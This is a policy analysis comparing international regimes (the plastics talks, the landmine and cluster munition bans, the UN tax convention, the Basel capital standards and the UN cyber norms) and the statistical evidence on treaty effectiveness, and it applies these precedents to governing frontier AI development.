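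Cordano has written a guide for negotiators that gathers options for each article. Campaigners complained that the version published in August diluted key measures (SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026)). The version now under discussion has a new article on scope. According to an Associated Press report, KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, this article repeats the mandate's phrase about the full life cycle but includes language that delegates could use to exclude plastic production. It also excludes "hydrocarbons and their derivatives" from regulation and offers an exemption for national security.

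The phrase about hydrocarbons is odd in a plastics treaty, because most plastic comes from oil and gas. A party that took it literally could claim that the treaty does not cover plastic itself. Cordano told the Associated Press that plastic products "are not derivatives from hydrocarbons in this concept". If negotiators keep the phrase, it would help to include that explanation in the article.

Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". That is unfair to the guide as a whole, which also includes an option, opposed by the plastics industry, to phase out products containing harmful chemicals. But the new article does help the U.S. and Saudi side. A clause that excludes production would also make it harder for later meetings of the parties to add limits. Supporters of the mercury treaty justified its weak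 start by arguing that limits could be added later.

Cordano denies that he has removed plastic production from the negotiations and says he still expects an ambitious treaty by consensus (The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair* (2026)). Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### How many states, and how much plastic

About 100 countries, a little over half of those that attended in Geneva, want the treaty to deal with the growth of plastic production. They do not all want the same thing, since a government can ask the treaty to "address" production without supporting a cap.

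The resisting states' share of output depends on whether they include China. The United States and Saudi Arabia, which openly oppose any limit, together make somewhat less than a fifth of the world's plastic, and China makes about a third. China supported national commitments in Paris and resisted majority voting, but it has been less outspoken than Saudi Arabia about production. If one counts China and India, the resisting states produce more than half.

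### Could one state end the deadlock?

| | Mercury | Plastics |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A few thousand tonnes used a year; much of the pollution is a by-product of coal | Over 400 million tonnes made a year, by a large industry that exists to make it |
| Substitutes | Available for most of the listed products | Available for some products, but not for plastic in general |
| Money at stake | Filters for power plants; aid for poorer countries | Sales of oil, gas and polymers; possibly new donors |
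| Main opponents | The United States, then China and India | Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, the United States |
| After an American change of position | Others followed within the week | No real test so far |

Mercury was easier to agree on than plastics, mainly because few governments earned much from it. Even China and India were defending coal power rather than mercury itself, and they could keep their coal plants by fitting controls. Governments also exempted uses where mercury had no good replacement, such as the preservative that lets vaccines go without refrigeration. A plastics treaty could allow similar exemptions, but a limit on total production would still reduce the whole industry's sales. Oil exporters, which used similar tactics in the climate talks, would lose revenue directly.

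This also makes a repeat of Nairobi less likely. Australia and Mexico could easily drop their opposition to a mercury treaty once the Americans had moved. Saudi Arabia does not need American support to oppose limits on plastic, and it is used to being in a small minority. Whether other large producers would follow the United States was briefly tested in August 2024, when American officials reportedly said that the Biden administration would support targets for reducing production. None seems to have done so before the Busan session, by which time the Americans had retreated from mandatory limits. But the episode proves little, because no formal session took place in those three months and the presidential election then made any American promise look temporary.

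A change in China's position would probably matter more, because of its share of plastic output and because other developing countries would find it harder to present the dispute as one between rich and poor. China's break with India in 2013 is a hopeful precedent, but it followed years of domestic regulation that had brought China close to what the mercury treaty required. An equivalent for plastics would be a Chinese policy of limiting domestic production.

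Supporters could instead try to revive the voting rule. On the usual reading, abstentions do not count as votes, so 100 states could adopt a treaty if no more than 50 voted against it. This is conceivable because many governments have not committed to either side. But a treaty adopted over the objections of China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and India would cover less than half of world production, and manufacturers could move some of that production to countries outside the treaty. Moving the talks to another body with majority voting would have the same problem.

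## Landmine, cluster munition and tax treaties pursued over objections

A majority that cannot win over a blocking state can sometimes proceed without it, by moving the talks to another body or by allowing a vote. Governments did both to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997, and they banned cluster munitions in 2008 by leaving a consensus forum. African governments are now using both methods to change international tax rules. The United States is outside all three efforts.

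### How the landmine talks left Geneva

The landmine ban grew out of a failure in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus forum that now handles autonomous weapons. Its first review conference ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines, although more than 40 states wanted a total ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended the later talks on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that many people thought these rules were the strictest possible at the time.

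Canada then invited the states that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only about 50 governments publicly supported one at the time.

In June 1997, 97 of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration calling for a comprehensive ban on anti-personnel mines. When negotiations opened in Oslo that September, only states that supported the declaration could vote, though others could attend as observers. If consensus failed on an issue, a two-thirds majority could settle it.

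These rules mattered most when the United States asked for exceptions for mines kept for the defence of South Korea, mines in mixed weapons systems, and foreign-owned mines stored on a member's territory. In the CCW it could have withheld consent until it got some of these exceptions. In Oslo the other delegations refused all three, and the conference finished ahead of schedule. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's appeal, 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention.

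The treaty's supporters settled for weak verification. Some governments wanted a system like those in arms control treaties, while others thought detailed checks were unnecessary and might deter states. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. The treaty relies on regular reports from its members, with fact-finding missions in cases of doubt.

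Australia wanted a treaty that every state would join and suggested that this one might be a "permanent partial solution". The ICRC was less worried, pointing out that the vast majority of states had observed the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, even though two major powers had voted against it.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition scatters small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can remain dangerous for decades. In November 2006, several governments asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States and Russia had repeatedly blocked such negotiations, according to Arms Control Today, and the conference agreed only that experts should discuss how existing law applied.

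On the last day, Norway announced that it would start a process outside the CCW, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). The Acronym Institute reports that Foreign Minister Jonas Gahr Støre made the announcement. As prime minister, he launched the Call for Control of frontier AI with Finland's president in 2026.

Norway invited states that had said they were willing to develop a cluster munition treaty, and in February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude one by the end of 2008. Norway made the process easier to join by adding a line to this first declaration that encouraged states to keep working on the issue in other forums. A core group of six countries and the Holy See wrote the drafts. As in the landmine talks, only states that had endorsed a declaration of aims could take part in the final negotiation, in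 Dublin. All 107 participants adopted the convention by acclamation in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010.

Governments signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008, just over two years after Norway's announcement. CCW talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade, and in November 2026 the supporters of a treaty chose to stay in the CCW with a weak mandate.

### Stockpiles, producers and users

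Campaigners publish yearly reports on both weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises recent developments on mines. The figures for cluster munitions come from DanChurchAid, Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) and Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026).

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
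|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Stockpiles destroyed | Over 55 million mines, by 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets, by 42 countries |
| Major powers outside | Include the United States, Russia and India | Include the United States, Russia, China and India |
| Producers outside | 15 produce mines or keep the option; five seem active | 18 produce them or keep the option; evidence of new production in nine |
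| Recorded casualties, 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants of war | 1,063 |
| Withdrawals, 2025–2026 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the treaties changed their members' behaviour to some extent, although some governments might have scrapped old weapons anyway. Members have mostly kept their promises. Of the 162 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report that they hold no stocks, while Greece and Ukraine still hold mines in breach of the treaty. The five states that the latest report identifies as users of cluster munitions (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) are all outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

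Some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty also showed restraint for a long time. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country.

The treaty probably explains only part of American restraint on landmines. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, and President Clinton was an early champion of a ban, so the same change of opinion may have produced both the treaty and the restraint.

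That restraint was also easy to reverse. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use of mines. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual report, found signs that American forces may have dropped mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. That evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

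Israel acted similarly on cluster munitions. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States (Handicap International, 2026).

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed.

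The treaty's exit rule may have sped up these decisions. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The negotiators wanted to keep states from leaving when the ban mattered most, but the rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

Ukraine could not withdraw in time, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this. It has since produced and used mines. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting that December but did not punish Ukraine. They expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, a word that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak.

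### African governments take tax to the General Assembly

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has led the writing of international tax rules. Developing countries objected to how its latest plan, the two-pillar solution, divides the right to tax multinational companies. In December 2022 Nigeria, for the African Group, proposed a General Assembly resolution to begin talks on tax at the UN. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), a committee spent 2024 writing terms of reference for a framework convention and two protocols, and the Assembly then set up a body to negotiate all three by 2027.

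The majority won every vote in the process. The 2024 figures come from two reports by RegFollower, a tax news service, and the 2025 figures come from the Bulletin.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Approve the terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| November 2024 | Approve them in the Second Committee | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| November 2024 | Keep a paragraph that did not mention consensus | 121 | 47 | 5 |
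| December 2024 | Approve them in the General Assembly | 119 | 9 | 43 |
| February 2025 | Require decisions by consensus | 42 | 98 | 10 |

The nine states that voted against the text in committee were Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Many more governments disliked the text's failure to mention consensus, including those of the EU, which had asked for a separate vote on the paragraph in question. Most of them seem to have abstained on the whole text instead of opposing it, which made it easier for them to join the negotiations.

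### The American walkout and the vote on consensus

The negotiators first met in New York in February 2025 to settle their procedure. On the first day the American delegate said that the convention's goals were inconsistent with American priorities and that Washington would reject and oppose the outcome. The delegation then walked out. It called on others to follow, but none did, according to *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025), a statement by Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups.

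The remaining objectors asked for decisions by consensus, mainly for a practical reason. Tax rules are much more useful if most countries apply the same ones. If two governments claim the right to tax the same profit, the company may have to pay twice. Singapore, which had voted for the terms of reference, argued that countries would not widely adopt rules decided by a simple majority. The EU said that only consensus could make the process inclusive, and Britain, Japan and Switzerland wanted broad agreement for similar reasons.

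The African Group replied that it also aimed for consensus but needed a vote to break deadlocks and meet the timetable. Other supporters of voting said that requiring consensus would give groups of countries a veto. Norway and Mexico proposed a compromise that would let a two-thirds majority decide once efforts to reach consensus had failed.

On the last day, France, Britain, Italy, Malta and Czechia proposed that decisions be made by consensus, and lost the vote 98 to 42. The American walkout had probably weakened their case. Eurodad found it odd that Europeans still wanted a rule that would let one country block all the others, days after the United States had announced that it opposed the outcome of the negotiations. The United States could not object while it was absent, but it could have returned for the final session.

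The committee then adopted its decision rule without objection. Delegates must first seek consensus. If that fails, a simple majority can decide on the convention, but decisions on the substance of a protocol need two thirds. The Bulletin's introduction gives two thirds as the threshold for all matters of substance. However, the Bulletin also records Canada's complaint about a simple majority, and the accounting firm EY (2025) describes the rule as Eurodad does.

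The threshold matters because the objectors are close to a blocking third. The 98 states that rejected the consensus amendment made up 70% of those voting for or against, and would have fallen short of two thirds if five of them had changed sides. The objectors therefore have a realistic chance of stopping a protocol but very little chance of stopping the convention.

### The tax talks in late 2026

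By July 2026 negotiators had drafts of the convention and of both protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes, which they discussed line by line in New York in August. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called this a procedural gain for African governments, but noted that the talks had not resolved who may tax what or how much authority the OECD would keep. A sixth session was under way in Nairobi in early December. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* expects three more sessions in the first half of 2027 and a vote that September.

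The majority has so far used its voting power cautiously. More than 100 campaign groups and trade unions complained that both draft protocols rely heavily on the existing system, including bilateral treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice (Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026)). They also wanted the convention to require multinational companies to report publicly on their activities in each country. The drafters may have left these changes out to make it easier for rich countries to join. A majority can adopt a treaty without rich countries, but it needs their cooperation to make the treaty useful.

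The African Group also wants the future parties to decide by simple majority (Pinner (2026), in *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions*). Some states support a duty to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match the convention (Pinner (2026), in *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). Such a duty would not bind the United States, and a party cannot rewrite a bilateral treaty alone. Valori reports that some experts already fear a "tax jungle", in which developing countries apply one set of rules and rich countries another.

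### When going ahead works

A treaty made without the objectors seems to work best when its members do much of the harm themselves or can protect their own people by acting alone. The Mine Ban Treaty partly meets this condition. A country that clears its minefields makes its citizens safer whatever Russia or the United States does, and 32 members have cleared all their known mines. Of the 54 countries and areas that recorded casualties in 2025, 39 belong to the treaty. But just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members.

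The Convention on Cluster Munitions stops its members from adding to the harm these weapons cause, but it does not bind the states that now cause most of it. Of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025, 927 were in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention.

Stigma can influence states outside a treaty, and the best evidence is that the United States has shown restraint on mines for more than two decades. But stigma seems to work mainly when states do not badly need the weapon. Finland and Poland had accepted the mine ban as law and still left when they felt threatened, so disapproval alone is unlikely to restrain states that never accepted it. In tax, stigma has had little visible effect on the United States, which announced its opposition.

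Treaty members may also have practical leverage over outsiders. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to help anyone do what it bans, which could have made it harder for American forces to use mines alongside their allies. Canada weakened this leverage when it ratified the treaty by declaring that its soldiers could take part in UN operations with a state that used mines. NATO countries also discussed whether American mines could cross their territory.

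Governments should have more leverage in tax, because they can tax a foreign company's income from their own markets without the home country's consent, unless a bilateral treaty prevents it. The United States could retaliate, for example with tariffs, and nobody will know how many governments would accept that risk until the convention is in force.

### Applying the precedents to frontier AI

Oweke compares AI with tax to explain why many developing countries want AI governance at the UN, and warns that if the UN fails, exclusive clubs will write the rules. The argument is more about legitimacy than control. It gives good reasons for starting at the UN but does not show that a majority there could restrain the leading developers.

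Support for a larger UN role also looks weaker in AI than it did in tax. The tax terms of reference passed in committee by 125 votes to 9, while the vote on Russia's AI draft in November 2026 was 79 to 57. But some governments probably voted against Russia more than against the text, so an African or cross-regional proposal might do better.

The more serious objection is that the United States and China lead frontier AI development. They hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel, so a treaty without them would leave out most of the activity it was meant to govern. A country that bans dangerous AI development at home also gains much less than one that clears its minefields, because a model built elsewhere could still harm it. And both governments see AI as a source of national power, so stigma would do little to restrain them.

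Leverage is the most promising of the three conditions for AI. Willing states, such as the signatories of the Call for Control, could make testing a condition of selling frontier models in their markets. Some of these states also control parts of the chip supply chain. Notably, the Netherlands is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. But it belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and is unlikely to use that position against the United States.

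A treaty of this kind would still not cover models that a company uses only internally, and if its members bought mostly American models, it would put more pressure on American companies than on Chinese ones. An Ottawa-style treaty on frontier AI therefore makes more sense as a set of conditions for access to members' markets than as a way to stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building a dangerous system.

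## Bank capital rules and cyber norms, two voluntary regimes compared

Compliance with voluntary agreements is as uneven as compliance with treaties. Most large financial centres have written non-binding international capital rules into their own law, at some cost to their banks. Governments have agreed on eleven non-binding norms for cyber operations, but many now accuse one another of ignoring them. Legal form cannot explain the difference, because neither agreement is legally binding.

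### The Basel capital standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. The central bank governors of the leading industrial countries created it in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, left foreign banks with losses. It now has 27 member jurisdictions. The Committee cannot make law, and no parliament ratifies its agreements. Members commit to putting its standards into their national rules, but a member that fails to do so breaks no treaty.

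The best-known standard limits how much a bank can lend for each dollar its shareholders have at stake:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. Under the first accord, in 1988, business loans counted at 100%, home mortgages at 50% and the bonds of rich countries' governments at zero. A bank with $100 billion in business loans, $100 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in such bonds therefore had risk-weighted assets of $150 billion and needed at least $12 billion of capital.

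After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee wrote stricter standards, known as Basel III. They require more capital, enough liquid assets to survive a run, and a minimum leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. Large banks may estimate risk with their own models instead of the standard formula, and some models produced suspiciously low figures. The last part of Basel III therefore sets an "output floor". A bank with $150 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method must report at least 72.5% of that, or about $109 billion.

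### Why regulators adopted rules they could ignore

Capital is expensive for banks. If one country requires $12 billion for a set of loans and another requires $6 billion, banks from the second country can lend more cheaply. In the 1980s American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard, and foreign banks in New York and London had reason to think it would apply to them too. The Committee agreed on the first accord the following year. The accord was voluntary, but if Japan had refused it, its banks would probably have been treated worse in the two most important financial markets.

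Investors added to the pressure. They demand higher returns from banks that look fragile, and a common ratio makes banks in different countries easier to compare. A regulator that rejects the standard invites doubts about its banks, which helps explain why many countries outside the Committee also adopted the 1988 accord. But market pressure rewards the appearance of compliance. In the late 1990s, Japanese regulators let weak banks count expected future tax savings as capital, which raised their reported ratios without adding any money to absorb losses.

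The Committee has checked national rules since 2012. Assessors from other members compare each jurisdiction's regulations with the standard, then publish a report with a grade. They had reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital by 2016, and on stable funding and large exposures by 2025, according to the Basel Committee (2026). In December 2025, the Committee graded Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest grade (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025).

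*Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, from the trade publication Risk.net, counts 98 flaws that the reviews found in national versions of Basel III, 32 of them material. Most members had fixed most of theirs, though some were slow. But in 2014 assessors graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU has kept some of the exemptions that led to that grade, including one for derivatives contracts with ordinary companies.

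Banks seem to take the grades seriously. *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (Carney 2025), written for the American Bankers Association, argues that assessors should recognise outcomes instead of checking boxes. A lobby would have little reason to criticise the method if the grades had no influence on regulators. How much of the adoption is due to the reviews is less clear, because competition and investors had been pushing regulators in the same direction since long before 2012.

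### The delays to the final Basel III rules

The final standards were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, with some elements phased in over five years. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of members had published all the rules, but only 47% had put them all into effect. That percentage is consistent with nine of 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU once and leaving out Russia, whose entry the Committee has not updated since 2021. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) reports progress as of a year earlier.

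| Standard in force | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% of members | Around 85% |
| Risk that a derivatives partner's credit worsens | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, meaning losses on trading | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

The rules on market risk lag furthest behind, and they matter most to the large trading banks that compete directly with American ones. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the final rules that would have raised big banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against the proposal, and the regulators never completed it. Britain then postponed its whole package to January 2027 while it waited to see what the American regulators would do, and the EU postponed its market risk rules to the same date.

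Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 American regulators published new proposals with adjustments specific to the United States. Competition helped spread the Basel standards in 1988, when the United States wanted them, but slowed their adoption once the United States hesitated.

Most members have nevertheless announced that banks must apply the standards by April 2027. A delay of about four years is long, but the rules are demanding, and no member had a legal duty to adopt them.

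A different weakness is that a published grade describes the rules on the day of the review, and a government can loosen them afterwards. Assessors reviewed the American liquidity rules in July 2017. Two years later, American regulators relaxed them for medium-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which no longer had to meet the Basel liquidity ratio, collapsed in a run in March 2023, though meeting the ratio might not have saved it.

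### The eleven cyber norms of 2015

Russia has wanted a UN treaty on cyber security for more than two decades. The United States considered such a treaty unverifiable, because the difference between a cyber weapon and other computer code can depend on the programmer's intent (Nye, 2021). Governments agreed on voluntary norms instead. Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, set out eleven of them in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

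Three of the norms ask states to hold back. States should not:

- knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts
- intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, contrary to their obligations under international law
- harm other countries' computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks

The other eight ask states to act. States should cooperate on security, consider all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help prosecute criminals and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and encourage people to report software flaws.

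The norms commit states to less than they appear to. According to the report, they are not meant to limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The norm on infrastructure covers only a state's conduct "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that accepts it gives up nothing that was lawful before. Spying on a power company's network, or hiding software there for use in a future war, may fall outside it. The European think tank interface finds such norms too ambiguous to guide people who plan or judge operations. The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on states to be guided by it.

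### Why the United States and its allies preferred norms to a treaty

According to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got its preferred wording on critical infrastructure and emergency teams into the text of the norms.

American and European officials also feared what a treaty would contain. In the parallel debate about cybercrime, Russia hoped for a global treaty that would criminalise a broader range of online content, according to Lawfare. Russia also offered the United States a mutual promise not to interfere in domestic politics. According to CFR, Moscow would always have seen Washington as breaking that promise, because the Kremlin regarded independent journalism such as the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, as the work of American intelligence.

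The later history of the UN cybercrime convention partly supports this fear. States began signing the convention in Hanoi in 2025. It is still untested, but Russia has proposed a protocol covering extremism and "offenses involving historical content", and China wants to criminalise spreading false information with AI (Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). On the other hand, although Russia had proposed the convention, it left out most content offences because Western governments took part in the talks and argued for a narrower text.

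Russia's case for a binding agreement on state conduct has some force too. Its delegates argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). Cuba and Iran added that only 20 states had written the norms. Russia proposed a draft convention, co-sponsored by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. The United States, Canada, Germany, Estonia and Poland replied that the real problem was states' failure to comply with the existing framework.

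This reply causes problems for both sides. If governments ignore norms they have accepted, a treaty without verification would probably do little better, but widespread non-compliance also weakens the case for voluntary commitments. Russia is an unlikely advocate of binding rules in any case, since it has resisted them for autonomous weapons and been accused of some of the worst cyberattacks.

### Breaches and attribution

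In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. Russia had helped write the infrastructure norm, and an attack on a power grid is close to a textbook example of what it forbids.

More recent cases are similar. In 2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked hackers, among others, had exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software. The targets included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In February 2025 an American delegate at the UN accused China of planting hidden access points in critical infrastructure around the world. China asked whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same (RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*).

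ICT4Peace's *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour* describes foreign ministries endorsing the norms while their countries' military or intelligence units violate them. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece, argues that states have never applied the norm on territory, and cites fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020.

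These examples are not a full count of breaches. The norms may also have prevented some attacks, which nobody would be able to observe. But the examples do show that a state can be publicly accused of a serious breach and keep its place in the talks.

The main way to hold states to the norms is attribution, a public finding that a particular state was behind an operation. France cited violations of the norms when it first blamed another state for cyberattacks, and Czechia has done so too. The norms help accusers by giving them agreed terms for explaining what was wrong. But attribution takes time, the evidence is often secret, and the accused government can deny responsibility.

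### The permanent UN mechanism

From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed cyber security. Delegates spoke more than 800 times on the norms alone but largely kept to their initial positions. In July 2025 they agreed by consensus on a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. It has two thematic groups, one mainly for helping countries build their defences. Political divisions blocked a proposed group on international law.

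The working group's chair had also drafted a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. It had wide support, but states left it out of the agreed text as part of a compromise over wording on new norms, and only took note of it. Although both the checklist and the norms were voluntary, the checklist could not win the consensus needed for adoption.

The Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Kommersant reported that Russia and some other states again wanted new binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, insisted on voluntary ones. States also argued about who could attend. They blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, and Russia objected to 43 of them (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). Any state can block an organisation without giving a reason. According to Kommersant, European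 states rejected some Russian organisations too. Many of the blocked organisations investigate cyberattacks, so the rule excludes some of the people best able to identify who is breaking the norms.

### What the statistics say about treaties

A comparison of two regimes can only suggest explanations. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) conducted the largest statistical study of international agreements, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to be combined.

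The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows, child labour and pollution. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A z-statistic above about 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure how large an effect is. A treaty that cuts pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 1%, has the same z-statistic as one that cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 10%.

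Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for violations.

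The researchers also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, for several reasons:

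- States choose which treaties to join, as Downs and colleagues stressed, so differences between members and non-members may have existed beforehand.
- Some treaties help everyone. If a treaty reduces pollution worldwide, comparing members with non-members will understate what it did.
- The 53 treaties are a tiny share of more than 250,000, and researchers choose to study the ones that have data.
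- A failure to find an effect may reflect weak studies, which Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge.
- Negotiators may add enforcement only where governments already care about results, in which case enforcement would not be the cause.

Even the trade result is not fully settled, because economists still disagree about how much World Trade Organization membership increases trade.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* includes only treaties. Its planned subgroups covered matters such as policy field, enforcement and the number of countries, with no category for non-binding texts. Its data therefore cannot show whether voluntary agreements work better or worse than binding ones.

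Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). This hints that legal obligation was not the main cause, since the effects should otherwise have grown once the treaties took effect. Hoffman attributes the pattern to negotiation changing what governments consider normal, which could also happen with a voluntary text. Alternatively, governments may have changed their policies before they signed.

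Researchers have tested few non-binding agreements in this way. One exception is the World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad, which is meant to protect poor countries from losing doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, four years after the code's adoption, most interviewees in four rich countries saw no significant change in policy because of it. The countries asked to hold back were the ones that benefited from recruiting, much as the states asked to limit cyber operations are the ones that benefit from them.

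### Why one regime held better

| | Basel standards | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays when a state ignores the rules | Largely its own banks, through dearer funding and trouble in foreign markets | Mostly the victims |
| What outsiders can see | Published regulations and capital ratios | Secret operations, which the suspected state denies |
| Review | Graded reports on every member | Voluntary surveys by each state of its own conduct |
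| Precision | Numerical minimums | General wording with room for exceptions |

The two regimes differ in all these respects at once, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference matters most. The number of states involved is probably not the main one. Studies of treaties suggest that smaller negotiations produce better results, but 20 states wrote the cyber norms and the Basel Committee has 27 members.

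The most important difference seems to be the private cost of non-compliance. Without that cost, review has a mixed record. Governments report regularly under the Vienna Declaration on nuclear safety, but it has had no clear effect on reactors, and Hoffman and colleagues found that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference in the treaties they studied outside trade and finance. The Basel reviews have more influence because investors, rival banks and foreign regulators can act on the findings. In cyber security, nobody outside government has comparable leverage over a state that breaks the norms.

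The two regimes also differ in how easily outsiders can observe conduct, which matters because violations must be seen before they can be punished. The regulations that put Basel into effect are public, while cyber operations depend on secrecy. Observability also matters for AI companies' pledges. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where outsiders see very little. Basel has a similar problem with banks' own risk models, which are difficult to check from outside. The Committee had to add the output floor because it could not rely on them.

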